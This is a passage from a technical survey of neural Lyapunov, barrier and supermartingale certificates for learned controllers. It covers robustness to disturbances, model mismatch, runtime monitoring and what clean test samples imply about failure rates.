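The formula makes $V$ zero at the target, $x = 0$, and positive elsewhere for any weights. In the robot example, a residual of 2 at the start and 0 at the other two points would change the values from 3, 4, 0 to 5, 4, 0.

They also stop requiring $V$ to fall at every step. Let $x_1, \dots, x_M$ be the next $M$ states. The new condition is

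$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i(x)\,V(x_i) \;\le\; 0.98\,V(x),$$

where the weights $\sigma_i(x)$ are non-negative and average 1. Another network chooses them separately for each state. The robot passes without any residual, since with $M = 2$ and equal weights the average of 4 and 0 is 2, well below 3.

This condition still implies convergence. If all of the next $M$ values were above $0.98V(x)$, their weighted average would be too, so at least one must be at or below $0.98V(x)$. Applying the condition again from that state, and repeating, gives a sequence of states at most $M$ steps apart along which $V$ shrinks by at least 2 per cent each time. The states in between also approach the target, provided that one step can enlarge a displacement by at most a fixed factor.

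On the linear example, a two-step version of the older test works for $\gamma$ above 0.623, and the bound moves closer to 1/3 as the number of steps grows.

The relaxed condition does not guarantee forward invariance. The set $V \le 3.5$ contains the robot's starting point but not the point 2 metres away, so the robot leaves the set and comes back. Such a certificate guarantees that the system arrives, but not that it stays inside the certified region on the way.

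When the weights are fixed, adding future values of $V$ to the present one recovers an ordinary Lyapunov function. For two steps with equal weights, this function is $W(x) = V(x) + \tfrac12 V(x')$, which goes from 5 to 4 to 0 for the robot, and its sublevel sets are forward-invariant. Long and colleagues give a different formula, which does not always produce a Lyapunov function. It permits $V(x) + 0.1V(x')$, which rises from 3.4 to 4 for the robot. Their convergence theorem does not depend on this formula.

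### What Long and colleagues proved and what they sampled

The policies were trained with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms on two swing-up tasks, a pendulum from Gymnasium and a cart and pole from the DeepMind Control Suite. Both are widely used collections of simulated environments. The pendulum's motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the policy has to swing it back and forth first. For the pendulum, Long and colleagues looked 15 steps ahead, and training the certificate took about 40 minutes. For the cart and pole, they looked 20 steps ahead, and training took about 4 hours.

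Three pendulum policies each satisfied the condition at all 10,000 sampled states, and two cart-and-pole policies each satisfied it at all one million. The third algorithm's cart-and-pole policy failed to stabilize the system from some starting states. The paper describes the five policies that passed as certified, but the test covered only sampled states. With no failures among 10,000 samples, violations could still occupy up to about 0.03 per cent of the pendulum's state space, at 95 per cent confidence. The test also excludes a ball around the target, because the trained policies tend to settle near the target rather than exactly on it.

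Long and colleagues obtained formal proofs with alpha-beta-CROWN, but only for controllers that they trained together with the certificate, using fixed weights and at most three steps. Going from one step to three doubled the certified region for a pendulum and enlarged it by 10 per cent for a planar quadrotor. Proving the condition for the swing-up policies would mean passing bounds through the policy and the plant 15 or 20 times in a row, and the bounds would get looser with each pass. Long and colleagues describe this kind of verification as still computationally challenging for existing tools.

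### Retraining until the proof succeeds

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) shows what retraining can achieve for a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another one while obeying a speed limit that tightens as the two get closer. The state consists of two position and two velocity variables.

Controllers of seven sizes were first trained by reinforcement learning alone, and each was run 4,000 times. Five of the seven docked in every trial, but compliance with the speed limit varied widely. A network with two layers of 32 neurons obeyed the limit in 5 per cent of trials, one with two layers of 64 in all of them, and one with two layers of 200 in 92 per cent.

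Their certificate covers both requirements with a single function, $V$. It must be at most 1 at every starting state and at least 1.00001 at every unsafe state. Wherever $V$ is at most 1 and the craft has not docked, $V$ must fall by at least $10^{-7}$ in the next step. A trajectory therefore starts below the unsafe level and can never climb to it. Since $V$ has a lower bound, it cannot fall forever, so the craft must eventually dock. The guarantee is weak on timing, because it allows ten million steps for every unit by which $V$ can fall. In simulation, most of the controllers docked in 50 to 60 steps.

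Mandal and colleagues used a controller with two hidden layers of 20 neurons and a certificate network with two layers of 30. They trained both on counterexamples until the verifier Marabou found no more. They made five runs of up to 12 hours for each of five starting regions, which extended from 1 to 5 metres from the target along each axis. The plain method succeeded once in 25 runs, on the smallest region. When they set $V$ by hand in the docking zone and the unsafe zone, so that the network had less to learn, all five runs succeeded for 2 metres, in 1.2 to 2.3 hours. Two of five succeeded for 3 metres, and none for 4.

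A chain of controllers extends the range, each bringing the craft into the region that the previous certificate covers. Five stages reached 11 metres in 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest run at each stage. The proof covers the five retrained controllers and the rule for switching between them, but the policy that reinforcement learning originally produced has no certificate.

### Value functions for constraints

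A value function need not add up rewards. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, keep the policy fixed and use the worst constraint violation on the whole future trajectory. Let $g(x)$ be positive when a state breaks the constraint, for example when the pole leans too far. Then

$$V(x) = \max\{g(x),\, V(x')\}.$$

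This $V$ never increases from one state to the next, because $V(x')$ is one of the two numbers in the maximum. The set $V \le 0$ is forward-invariant and contains exactly the states from which the policy stays safe, so an exact $V$ would certify all of them.

Learning again needs a discount, because repeated updates may not converge without one. The discounted version replaces the right-hand side with $(1-\gamma)g(x) + \gamma\max\{g(x), V(x')\}$, which can mark unsafe states as safe. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, the present state is safe with $g(x) = -1$, and the next state slightly violates the constraint, with $V(x') = 0.1$. The present state's value is then $-0.1 + 0.09 = -0.01$, so it is marked as safe even though the next state violates the constraint.

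Yang, Hu and colleagues therefore train the learned $V$ further on counterexamples until a mixed-integer solver proves that every state with $V \le 0$ satisfies the constraint and leads to a state that also has $V \le 0$. The value network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. They obtained a proof for all nine tasks in their benchmark, Cersyve-9, using an ordinary eight-core processor.

| Task | State variables | Further training (s) | Final proof (s) | Share of safe states certified |
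|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 29 | 0.5 | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 31 | 3.9 | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 175 | 12 | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 185 | 1.4 | 75% |
| Quadrotor (height and roll) | 4 | 55 | 2.9 | 91% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 83 | 172 | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | 322 | 48 | 59% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 854 | 5.5 | 40% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 334 | 312 | 87% |

The last column measures conservatism directly, which few papers do. Yang, Hu and colleagues sampled states and counted a state as safe if the policy stayed within the constraint for 100 steps.

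A basic version of the method failed on four of the nine tasks. On three it exceeded the two-hour limit, and on the robot arm the certified set shrank to nothing. One remedy was to penalize networks in which neighbouring states activate different ReLUs, so that the solver has fewer cases to examine. Another was to lower $V$ at states that satisfy the constraint and enter the certified set in one step, since such states can safely join the set. Without the second remedy, the certified share on the cart and pole was 1.4 per cent.

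In eight of the tasks, the policy is a linear controller that the researchers designed by hand. Only the robot dog uses a policy from reinforcement learning, which He and colleagues had trained in 2024 to run to a goal without hitting obstacles. Yang, Hu and colleagues left this policy unchanged, so of these results, the robot dog comes closest to certifying an existing agent. The 2024 project's own value network, which came without a proof, marked one starting state as safe even though the dog hit the obstacle from there. The new network marks that state as unsafe.

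However, the proof applies to a small network, fitted to recorded data, that stands in for the robot dog and its policy together. The analysis ignores the difference between this network and the real system. Yang, Hu and colleagues say the method is currently limited to six state variables.

### The reward and the intended target

The cost is the only term in the formula for the change in $V$ that reflects what the designers wanted. If the cost omits a requirement, $V$ can fall at every step while the agent violates that requirement. The spacecraft controller with two layers of 32 neurons docked in all 4,000 trials. A certificate for docking alone might well exist for it, even though it broke the speed limit 95 per cent of the time.

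Making the value function more accurate does not help with this. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a value function for a block that slides without friction and has to reach a target zone. The solver dReal then proved that the network satisfies the equation for the optimal value to within 0.1 throughout a box. From this they conclude that the network is within 0.1 of the true optimal value, and that the block can reach the target from any state where the network's output is below −0.1. (The conclusion needs a further assumption, because a fast block can leave the box and the proof does not cover what happens outside.)

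A margin of 0.1 is large here, since no state has a true value below −0.5. Even with a perfect network, the method could not certify a block that needs more than 1.6 seconds to arrive, and a block at rest at the edge of the box needs at least 2 seconds. A tighter bound would fix this problem, but it would still measure closeness to the optimum for the cost that Solanki and colleagues specified.

The function that Long and colleagues use depends less on the reward than it appears to. They subtract $J(0)$ and $\varphi(0)$ to place its zero at a state they choose, regardless of where the reward would have put it. If the policy settles at some other state, the next $M$ states are all the same as the present one. The average of $V$ over them then cannot be below its present value, so the condition fails there whatever residual the training finds. A separately stated target can therefore expose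 a policy that learned to go to the wrong place, provided that the designers can describe the right place as a state of the plant.

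## Certificates under disturbance, model error and on hardware

Most of the proofs so far allow only for a displaced starting state. To cover outside pushes, sensor error and model error as well, designers usually bound each one and require the certificate to hold for everything within those bounds. Finding bounds that hold for the real machine is harder than the mathematics, which is fairly simple.

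### The theorem for bounded disturbances

Let the closed loop be $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, w_t)$, where $w_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$. The tutorial by Li and colleagues requires two things of every state $x$ in the box $B$ with $V(x) \le \rho$, and of every permitted disturbance $w$:

$$V(f(x,w)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) + \psi(w) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x,w) \in B.$$

As before, $\kappa$ is the fraction of $V$ that the closed loop removes in one step. $\psi(w)$ is the most that a disturbance $w$ can add to $V$ in one step, whatever the state. The permitted disturbances are those with $\psi(w) \le v$, so none of them can add more than $v$ in one step.

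If $v/\kappa \le \rho$, a state that starts in $B$ with $V$ at or below $\rho$ stays there forever, because after one step $V$ is at most

$$(1-\kappa)\rho + v \;\le\; (1-\kappa)\rho + \kappa\rho \;=\; \rho.$$

The loss and the gain balance when $V$ equals $v/\kappa$. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives $V(x_t) \le (1-\kappa)^t V(x_0) + v/\kappa$, so $V$ eventually falls to about that level or lower, wherever in the set it started. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $v = 0.05$, the level is 0.5, as in the cart example at the start.

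The verifier must now check every pair $(x, w)$, so each component of the disturbance adds a dimension to the box. For a planar quadrotor pushed sideways and vertically, the box has eight dimensions instead of six, although the verifier needs few cuts along the two extra dimensions if the range of pushes is narrow.

The method of checking can affect the size of the certified region more than training does. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) studies a pendulum with a disturbance on its control input. An older method describes the nonlinear parts of the system by quadratic inequalities, which also permit behaviour that never occurs. For the same policy and the same $V$, alpha-beta-CROWN certified a region 51 times larger in volume than the older method did. Training $V$ raised the factor to 67.5, and training the policy as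 well raised it to 78.1.

### What robustness costs in one dimension

Add a disturbance to the plant from the section on stability theorems:

$$\dot x = x^3 - x + w, \qquad |w| \le \bar w.$$

At the right-hand edge of the set $|x| \le r$, the worst push makes the velocity $r^3 - r + \bar w$. The state cannot cross the edge if this is zero or negative, and the left-hand edge is the same by symmetry. The set is therefore invariant exactly when

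$$r - r^3 \ge \bar w.$$

The left side is largest at $r = 0.577$, where it equals 0.385. If $\bar w$ is below 0.385, the condition holds between two values of $r$. The larger value gives the largest invariant set, and the smaller gives the set that the state eventually approaches. The last column of the table shows how much of the original twelve-dimensional cube remains when twelve of these plants run side by side.

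| Largest push $\bar w$ | Largest invariant set | The state ends up within | Share of the cube, twelve plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.946 | 0.101 | 51% |
| 0.2 | 0.879 | 0.209 | 21% |
| 0.3 | 0.786 | 0.339 | 5.6% |
| 0.385 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.14% |
| above 0.385 | none | – | – |

The theorem can give these sets exactly. In continuous time its condition becomes $\dot V \le -\kappa V + \psi(w)$. With $V = x^2$, $\kappa = 1 - r^2$ and $\psi(w) = w^2/(1-r^2)$, the requirement $v/\kappa \le r^2$ reduces to $\bar w \le r - r^3$.

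A steady push of 0.2 drives the states between 0.879 and 1 to infinity, so a better proof could not certify them against that push. But if the wind never exceeds 0.05 in practice, most of them are safe, and the certificate excludes them only because the designer chose a cautious bound on the wind.

### Certificates trained for perturbed dynamics

A network trained on undisturbed equations may have almost no margin. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, require $V$ to fall by at least $\epsilon$ even if something displaces the next state by up to $\delta$ in every variable:

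$$V(x) - V(y) \ge \epsilon \quad \text{for every } y \text{ within } \delta \text{ of } f(x, \pi(x)).$$

One way to ensure that $V$ still falls under disturbance is to limit how steep it is. If $V$ falls by 0.01 in an undisturbed step and its slope is at most 1, a displacement smaller than 0.01 cannot undo the fall. Wang and colleagues tried this and two alternatives: training on the worst displacements that a gradient search could find, and requiring a larger fall at each training state to allow for the slope. They used a pendulum and the docking task of Mandal and colleagues, and used the verifier Marabou to search for the largest displacement $\delta$ under which it could prove that $V$ still falls.

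They also simulated each policy from 10,000 starting states while an attacker moved each next state towards the highest nearby value of $V$. A run succeeded if it reached the goal within 200 steps without entering the unsafe set.

| Training | Pendulum: certified $\delta$ | Pendulum: success, attack of 0.01 | Docking: certified $\delta$ | Docking: success, attack of 0.03 | Docking: success, attack of 0.05 |
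|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0015 | 39% | 0.0094 | 41% | 34% |
| Worst displacements found | 0.0078 | 89% | 0.0131 | 51% | 17% |
| Larger fall at training states | 0.0033 | 69% | 0.0156 | 100% | 86% |
| Limited slope | 0.0084 | 70% | 0.0172 | 100% | 83% |

Limiting the slope gave the largest certified bounds. On the pendulum, the new bound was 5.6 times the old one, which the paper describes as a gain of 4.6 times. Training against attacks did best on the pendulum, but on the docking task it did worse than ordinary training once the attack was much stronger than the 0.01 used in training.

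Under random displacements of up to 0.05, every policy in both tasks succeeded in every run. Testing with random noise alone would therefore have shown no difference between the ordinary docking policy and the robust ones, although an attack of the same size made the ordinary policy fail in two runs out of three. The attack uses each policy's own $V$ to decide where to push, so a different attack might cause more failures.

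The guarantee covers anything that displaces the next state by less than $\delta$, such as a gust or a small error in the equations. It does not cover errors in the policy's estimate of the current state unless someone works out how far those errors can displace the next state. Dawson, Qin and colleagues had already trained certificates for uncertain models in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2021). Yang and colleagues class that work with methods that learn from sampled data and do not yet give formal guarantees.

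### Regions that survive every disturbance

Disturbances also change the definition of the largest region that can be certified, because a disturbed system need not settle at a point. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2026) replaces the equilibrium with a target set that no permitted disturbance can push the state out of. The robust domain of attraction contains every starting state from which the system stays within its safety limits and converges to the target set under every sequence of permitted disturbances. In the one-dimensional example with disturbances of up to 0.2, the target set is $|x| \le 0.209$ and the robust domain is $|x| < 0.879$.

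Older methods often underestimate such domains because they fix the shape of $V$ in advance, usually as a quadratic, and so cannot adapt it to safety limits. Serry and colleagues track the set of all states the system could occupy after each step under any possible disturbance. They derive a Zubov-type equation for these sets, train a network to satisfy it, and certify a region with a verifier such as alpha-beta-CROWN or dReal.

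Proofs can reach far larger systems if they only need to show invariance, not convergence. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) trains policies together with an invariant polytope, a region with flat faces, for systems with more than 50 state variables. Its check resembles the one for $|x| \le r$ above, where it was enough to bound the velocity at the two edges. The method builds a larger system that tracks the bounds on the state, and one sign condition at a single point of that system proves the polytope invariant. This avoids cutting the interior into boxes, which kept the Lyapunov proofs from going beyond about eight variables.

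*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reaches 36 dimensions with a simulated four-legged robot, but its evidence is weaker because it comes from tests in simulation. The paper trains a barrier function by reinforcement learning against an adversary that chooses the disturbance. On a disturbed pendulum, where the largest robust safe set can be computed for comparison, the learned set nearly matches it. The pendulum test started 20 trajectories near the boundary of the set and applied the worst disturbance that a numerical search could find.

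### Sensor error and partial observation

In the one-dimensional example, a sensor error $e$ acts just like wind. The policy pushes with $-(x + e)$ instead of $-x$, so the closed loop is $\dot x = x^3 - x - e$ and the table above applies unchanged.

Strengthening the policy helps more against wind than against sensor error. With $u = -2x$, the plant tolerates wind of up to 1.09 instead of 0.385. But the stronger policy also doubles the effect of the sensor error, so the largest tolerable error rises only to 0.54.

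A policy may also lack a sensor for some of the state, like Yang and colleagues' pendulum policy, which measures only the angle. Its observer, which estimates the full state with the help of a second network $\phi$, updates the estimate $\hat x$ at each step:

$$\hat x_{t+1} = f(\hat x_t, u_t) + \phi(\hat x_t,\, y_t - h(\hat x_t)) - \phi(\hat x_t, 0).$$

The first term is the model's prediction. The sensor reading is $y_t$, and $h(\hat x_t)$ is the reading expected from the estimate. If the two readings agree, the network terms cancel, so a correct estimate stays correct whatever the weights. The state with zero estimation error can therefore serve as the equilibrium in the proof.

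This proof assumes that the sensor is exact, that the observer uses the true model, and that only the starting state and the starting estimate are uncertain. A noisy sensor would disturb the estimate at every step, and the certificate would need the allowance $\psi(w)$ in addition to the extra variables it already has.

### When the model is wrong

Model error can be treated as another disturbance if its effect has a known limit. Suppose, as before, that the cubic term of the real plant is twice as strong as in the equations. The error then adds a push of $x^3$, which stays below 0.2 for $|x| \le 0.585$, so a certificate for pushes of up to 0.2 covers the error within that range. A bound that varies with the state covers a wider range. Allowing a push of up to $|x|^3$ at each $x$ gives $r - r^3 \ge r^3$, or $r \le 0.707$, which is the true limit for the stronger plant.

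The calculation depends on knowing that the error is at most $x^3$. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that measurements alone cannot establish this bound.

Suppose a designer has a simulator, a limited number of single steps recorded on the real machine, and a fixed sequence of control inputs to certify. If the planned path passes through a spot with no measurement nearby, two machines could behave identically everywhere except at that spot, where one gets an extra push of $+a$ and the other of $-a$. Both fit the data perfectly, so a deterministic certifier must return the same answer for both. One step later the machines are $2a$ apart, so a predicted range that is right for both must be at least $2a$ wide, and the data do not limit $a$.

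To predict finite ranges that are correct for every machine consistent with the data, a certifier therefore has to assume something about the model error where nothing has been measured. Without such an assumption, it can stay correct only by declining to certify or by returning a range too wide to be useful.

Limiting the size and steepness of the error makes the width finite, but the width still has a minimum. If the data are consistent with $a = 0.01$ and differences between trajectories double at each step, any sound range must extend at least 0.32 to either side after five steps.

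Huang and colleagues state their theorems for fixed input sequences, such as the short bursts of actions that some robot policies produce, not for policies that react. The argument for unlimited width also applies to policies that react, because a policy cannot respond to the push before it happens. Feedback does help with the second result, because a good policy shrinks differences between trajectories instead of doubling them.

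### How well an assumed limit works

Huang and colleagues also built a certifier, ForeReach, that requires the user to supply a limit on how fast the model error can change with distance between states. Suppose the simulator was off by 0.02 at a measured state, the measurement is accurate to 0.01, and the error changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. At a state 0.1 away, the error must then lie between −0.04 and 0.08. ForeReach computes such an interval from every measurement, takes their intersection, and uses it to compute the range of states the system could reach. It issues a certificate only if this range avoids obstacles and stays within the domain where the limit applies.

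ForeReach was compared with a simpler method that derives an error bound from the data and assumes it holds everywhere. On a simulated point mass, the simpler method certified every plan that led away from the data, but its predicted range contained none of the actual trajectories, and half of the certified plans hit an obstacle. ForeReach certified none of these plans. It certified 99.8 per cent of the safe plans that stayed near the data.

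More data made the simpler method worse. On a simulated vehicle with six state variables, its range contained 42 per cent of the trajectories away from the data when it had 25 measurements, but 4.5 per cent when it had 400. The new measurements all came from one corridor, so they narrowed the range without adding information about where the plans went. ForeReach's results also depended on where the measurements were taken. With 400 measurements, it certified 70 per cent of the safe plans from a learned policy, and 97 per cent after the same number of measurements had been taken where that policy tends to go.

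The method's reliability depends on the limit the user supplies. ForeReach rejects a limit that two measurements contradict, but a limit that is far too small can still pass this test. In one trial, Huang and colleagues supplied a limit about 32 times too small. The measurements did not contradict it, ForeReach issued a certificate, and the simulated vehicle reached the obstacle. When they halved the limit again, the test rejected it in only 9 of 140 conditions.

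A trustworthy limit has to come from another source, such as physics. If the designer of the one-dimensional plant knows that the coefficient of the cubic term lies between 1 and 2, the error of the model $x^3 - x$ cannot change faster than $3x^2$, which is at most 3 for $x$ between −1 and 1. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) restricts the form of the equations instead. It builds the dynamics from a fixed list of functions whose coefficients come from noisy measurements, and requires $V$ to fall near the equilibrium for every set of coefficients that fits the data. If the check fails, training starts again. The guarantee fails if the true dynamics contain a term missing from the list.

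### Measuring the gap to a simulator

Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, try to measure the model error over a whole region. They run simple equations and a detailed physics simulator from the same grid of states and inputs, and train a network $\gamma(x,u)$ to lie above the difference between the two results at every grid point. To cover the points in between, they add a constant that depends on the grid spacing and on how fast the network and the difference can change. They then design a policy for the simple equations with a disturbance of up to the network's output plus this constant.

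One test used a wheeled robot that moves in a square 3 units wide. In the detailed simulator, a policy designed only for the simple equations drove the robot into an obstacle, while the policy that allowed for the difference between the equations and the simulator got it to its target. A test on a pendulum gave a similar result.

The bound is coarse compared with the robot's motion, which is at most 0.3 along each axis in one step. With the constants reported for the robot, accounting for points between the samples adds about 0.2 to a fitted gap of up to 0.11. Collecting the data and training took about a day and a half for a system with two state variables and two inputs.

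Sangeerth and Jagtap also estimate from samples how fast the difference can change. Huang and colleagues showed that samples cannot confirm this rate, so the guarantee for unsampled points depends on the estimate being high enough.

### Checking the certificate while the system runs

On any given run, a machine visits only a tiny part of its state space, so a proof about the rest is wasted effort. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, instead check the certificate during operation, only where the machine might go next. At each step, their monitor uses the system's equations and input limits to compute a region containing every state reachable within a chosen time. It does not need access to the policy. If the region touches unsafe states, the monitor checks the barrier conditions on the nearby part of the certificate's boundary.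 If a condition fails, it raises a warning so that a backup controller can take over.

The reduction in grid points grows with dimension, because a grid that covers a six-dimensional box with a trillion points has only about a hundred along a single path through it.

The test case is a simulated satellite with six state variables that approaches another satellite and acts every 0.1 seconds. An ordinary verifier timed out after two hours on a barrier network with eight layers of 16 neurons. The monitor showed that this barrier function was invalid, and took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average even when looking 20 seconds ahead. It found violations on 164 of 323 runs at that range but on only 5 when looking 4 seconds ahead, so a faulty certificate can still be good enough over most short periods.

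A warning helps only if the backup controller can still save the machine, which may be impossible when the machine is already near the edge of the safe region. The monitor also gives little protection against model error, because it predicts the next states with the same equations as the original proof. If the real satellite is heavier than the equations assume, the predicted region may not contain its path.

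### From simulators to machines

Wang, Huang, Henzinger and their colleagues tested their methods on simulated systems. Sangeerth and Jagtap, who study the gap between simulation and reality, leave tests on real machines to future work. Binny and colleagues recorded some of their demonstrations on a real robot arm, a Franka Emika Panda. These recordings test whether a network can reproduce real movements and still have a certificate, but not whether the arm, with its friction and delays, follows the motion the network prescribes.

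A hardware trial can refute a proof's assumptions more easily than it can support them. If the machine leaves a certified set, at least one assumption must have been false, though the trial doesn't show which one. The assumptions may still be false even if the machine stays inside.

Suppose an engineer has certified $|x| \le 0.879$ for disturbances of up to 0.2, but the cubic term of the real plant is 1.5 times as strong as in the model. Even with no disturbance, the real plant diverges from every state beyond 0.816. These states make up about 7 per cent of the certified set, so 20 trials from random starting points in the set have a 23 per cent chance of all succeeding. A single trial from 0.85 would expose the error. Hardware trials are therefore most informative when they start near the boundary of the certified set and apply the largest disturbance that the proof allows.

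## Guarantees that hold with high probability

A certificate for disturbances of up to 0.2 must hold even if the wind blows at full strength in the worst direction forever. Real gusts vary, and long runs of bad ones are rare. If the designer knows how the gusts are distributed, a proof can bound the chance of failure instead of ruling failure out. Such a proof is still deductive and covers every starting state in a set.

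Probability plays a different role when a proof is infeasible and the evidence is a random sample of test runs. The system may be entirely deterministic, and the uncertainty is about the states the sample missed. Both kinds of result can read "safe with probability 99.9 per cent", so they are easy to confuse.

### When V falls only on average

On a noisy system, a strong gust can raise $V$ under even the best policy. A supermartingale certificate therefore requires only that $V$ does not rise on average:

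$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t\bigr] \le V(x_t).$$

This bounds the chance of leaving the set $V < c$. If each run is stopped when $V$ reaches $c$, the average of $V$ over all runs never exceeds its starting value, $V(x_0)$. Since $V$ is never negative and is at least $c$ in every stopped run, the probability of stopping is at most $V(x_0)/c$. This result is called Ville's inequality.

Add noise to the plant $\dot x = x^3 - x$, with a strength proportional to the displacement:

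$$dx = (x^3 - x)\,dt + 0.5\,x\,dB,$$

where $dB$ is a random push that averages zero. With $V = x^2$, the average rate of change of $V$ is $-2x^2 + 2x^4 + 0.25x^2$. The last term comes from the noise, because a push outward raises $x^2$ by more than an equal push inward lowers it. $V$ falls on average wherever $x^2 < 0.875$, so a run from $x_0$ converges to zero with probability at least $1 - x_0^2/0.875$.

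For this equation we can also calculate the exact chance, which is the share of the area under $u^8e^{-4u^2}$, for positive $u$, that lies to the right of $|x_0|$.

| Start | Guaranteed by $V = x^2$ | Guaranteed by $V = x^4$ | Exact chance of converging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | 98% | 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 84% | 99.1% |
| 0.9 | 7% | nothing | 69% |
| 1.2 | nothing | nothing | 24% |

The guarantees are correct but far too pessimistic, and the better choice of $V$ depends on the starting state. The last row shows that noise can also help, since every run from 1.2 diverges without it.

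### Probabilistic regions of attraction

In *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025) define the $p$-region of attraction as the set of starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium with probability at least $p$. They train a network $W$ on a stochastic version of Zubov's equation, then use dReal to prove that $W$ decreases on average.

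The trained network fails this condition close to the equilibrium, so the method uses a quadratic function $V$ there. Suppose $W$ satisfies the condition up to the level $\beta_2$, except inside a small set that lies within $V \le c_1$, and $V$ satisfies it up to a higher level $c_2$. A run starting at $x_0$ reaches the set $V \le c_1$ with probability at least $1 - W(x_0)/\beta_2$, and from there converges with probability at least $1 - c_1/c_2$. The overall probability of convergence is at least the product of these two bounds, which is 85.5 per cent if they are 90 and 95 per cent.

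The only test system is a Van der Pol oscillator with two state variables, noise half the size of each variable, and no policy. The region verified with the network was larger than those verified with a quadratic function and with sum-of-squares programming. It also extended beyond the noiseless oscillator's region of attraction. From one starting point outside that region of attraction, more than 10 per cent of 10,000 simulated runs converged.

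The size of such a region can be misleading, because the guaranteed probability drops to zero at its edge. A 90 per cent guarantee from a single function requires $V(x_0) \le c/10$. If $V$ is quadratic, the states that meet this condition make up a tenth of the region in two dimensions and a millionth of it in twelve.

These results also assume that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium. Noise of constant strength would raise $V$ on average at its minimum, and would eventually push the state out of any bounded region. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2024), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, make the same assumption in a theorem about reaching a target, avoiding unsafe states on the way, and staying at the target afterwards. But they apply the theorem to a neural policy controlling a pendulum whose equation has noise of constant strength. The bound on arriving safely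 is unaffected, since its proof only covers the time up to arrival, but the bound on staying forever can't be right for this pendulum because the true probability is zero.

Many certificates therefore cover the system's behaviour only until it reaches the goal. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, require $V$ to be at most 1 at every starting state, at least 20 at every unsafe state, and falling on average in between. The system then has at least a $1 - 1/20$, or 95 per cent, chance of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state. They use certified training, so the proof is complete when the loss reaches zero. They also trained neural policies together with their certificates, which took about 23 hours in the hardest case, a tilt-rotor aircraft with three state variables. All simulated runs with these policies succeeded.

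### Checking the average during operation

A supermartingale proof depends on the assumed noise as well as the equations. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) test during operation whether $V$ still falls on average. $V$ can rise on a single step and still fall on average, so their monitor accumulates evidence by placing imaginary bets.

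The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. At each step it bets a fraction $\lambda$ of its wealth, and its total wealth is multiplied by $1 + \lambda W$. The score $W$ is never below −1, and it is positive if $V$ fell by less than the average decrease the certificate requires. While the certificate's condition holds, the expected score is zero or negative, so the wealth is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, an alarm that sounds when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever sounding falsely, however long the machine runs.

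Their example is a robot that climbs a hill in small steps and slips backwards a quarter of the time. Each slip scores ¾ and each forward step −¼. If the robot starts slipping half the time, a monitor that stakes everything reaches 100 after roughly 34 steps. If slips rise only to 30 per cent, even a monitor using the best fixed stake takes about 700 steps.

This monitor scores the changes in $V$ that actually occur, so it can detect a wrong model, which the monitor of Henzinger and colleagues cannot. It has a guaranteed limit on false alarms but no guarantee that it will detect a violation in time.

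### What a clean sample shows

Now suppose that there is no proof, only $N$ test runs from random starting states, all of which succeeded. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of starting states leads to failure, the chance of $N$ independent successes is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. This drops to 5 per cent when

$$\varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If the true failure fraction were larger than $3/N$, a sample of $N$ runs would contain no failures less than once in 20 times. This is what "95 per cent confidence that the failure fraction is below $3/N$" means. A million clean runs, as with the twelve-dimensional quadrotor that Li and colleagues tested, still allow a failure rate of three in a million, so a machine that starts a million times a day could fail three times a day on average.

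Raising the confidence from 95 per cent to 99.9999999 per cent takes only seven times as many runs, whereas lowering the failure fraction by a factor of a thousand takes a thousand times as many. The formula doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so sampling scales to large systems.

The runs must be independent, and the policy must not have been adjusted to pass them, but shrinking the certified region to exclude counterexamples is harmless. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) does this in its final test, which draws a million random states from a box and lowers the level of the region until it excludes every counterexample found. The limit of $3/N$ still holds. The counterexamples left in the region can fill more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the box only if every sample missed the lowest-level counterexamples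 that together fill a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it, and the chance of that is again $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Because the limit is a fraction of the whole box, the counterexamples may fill a larger fraction of the region. If the region fills 1 per cent of the box, up to 0.03 per cent of the region may consist of counterexamples.

### Where the failures may lie

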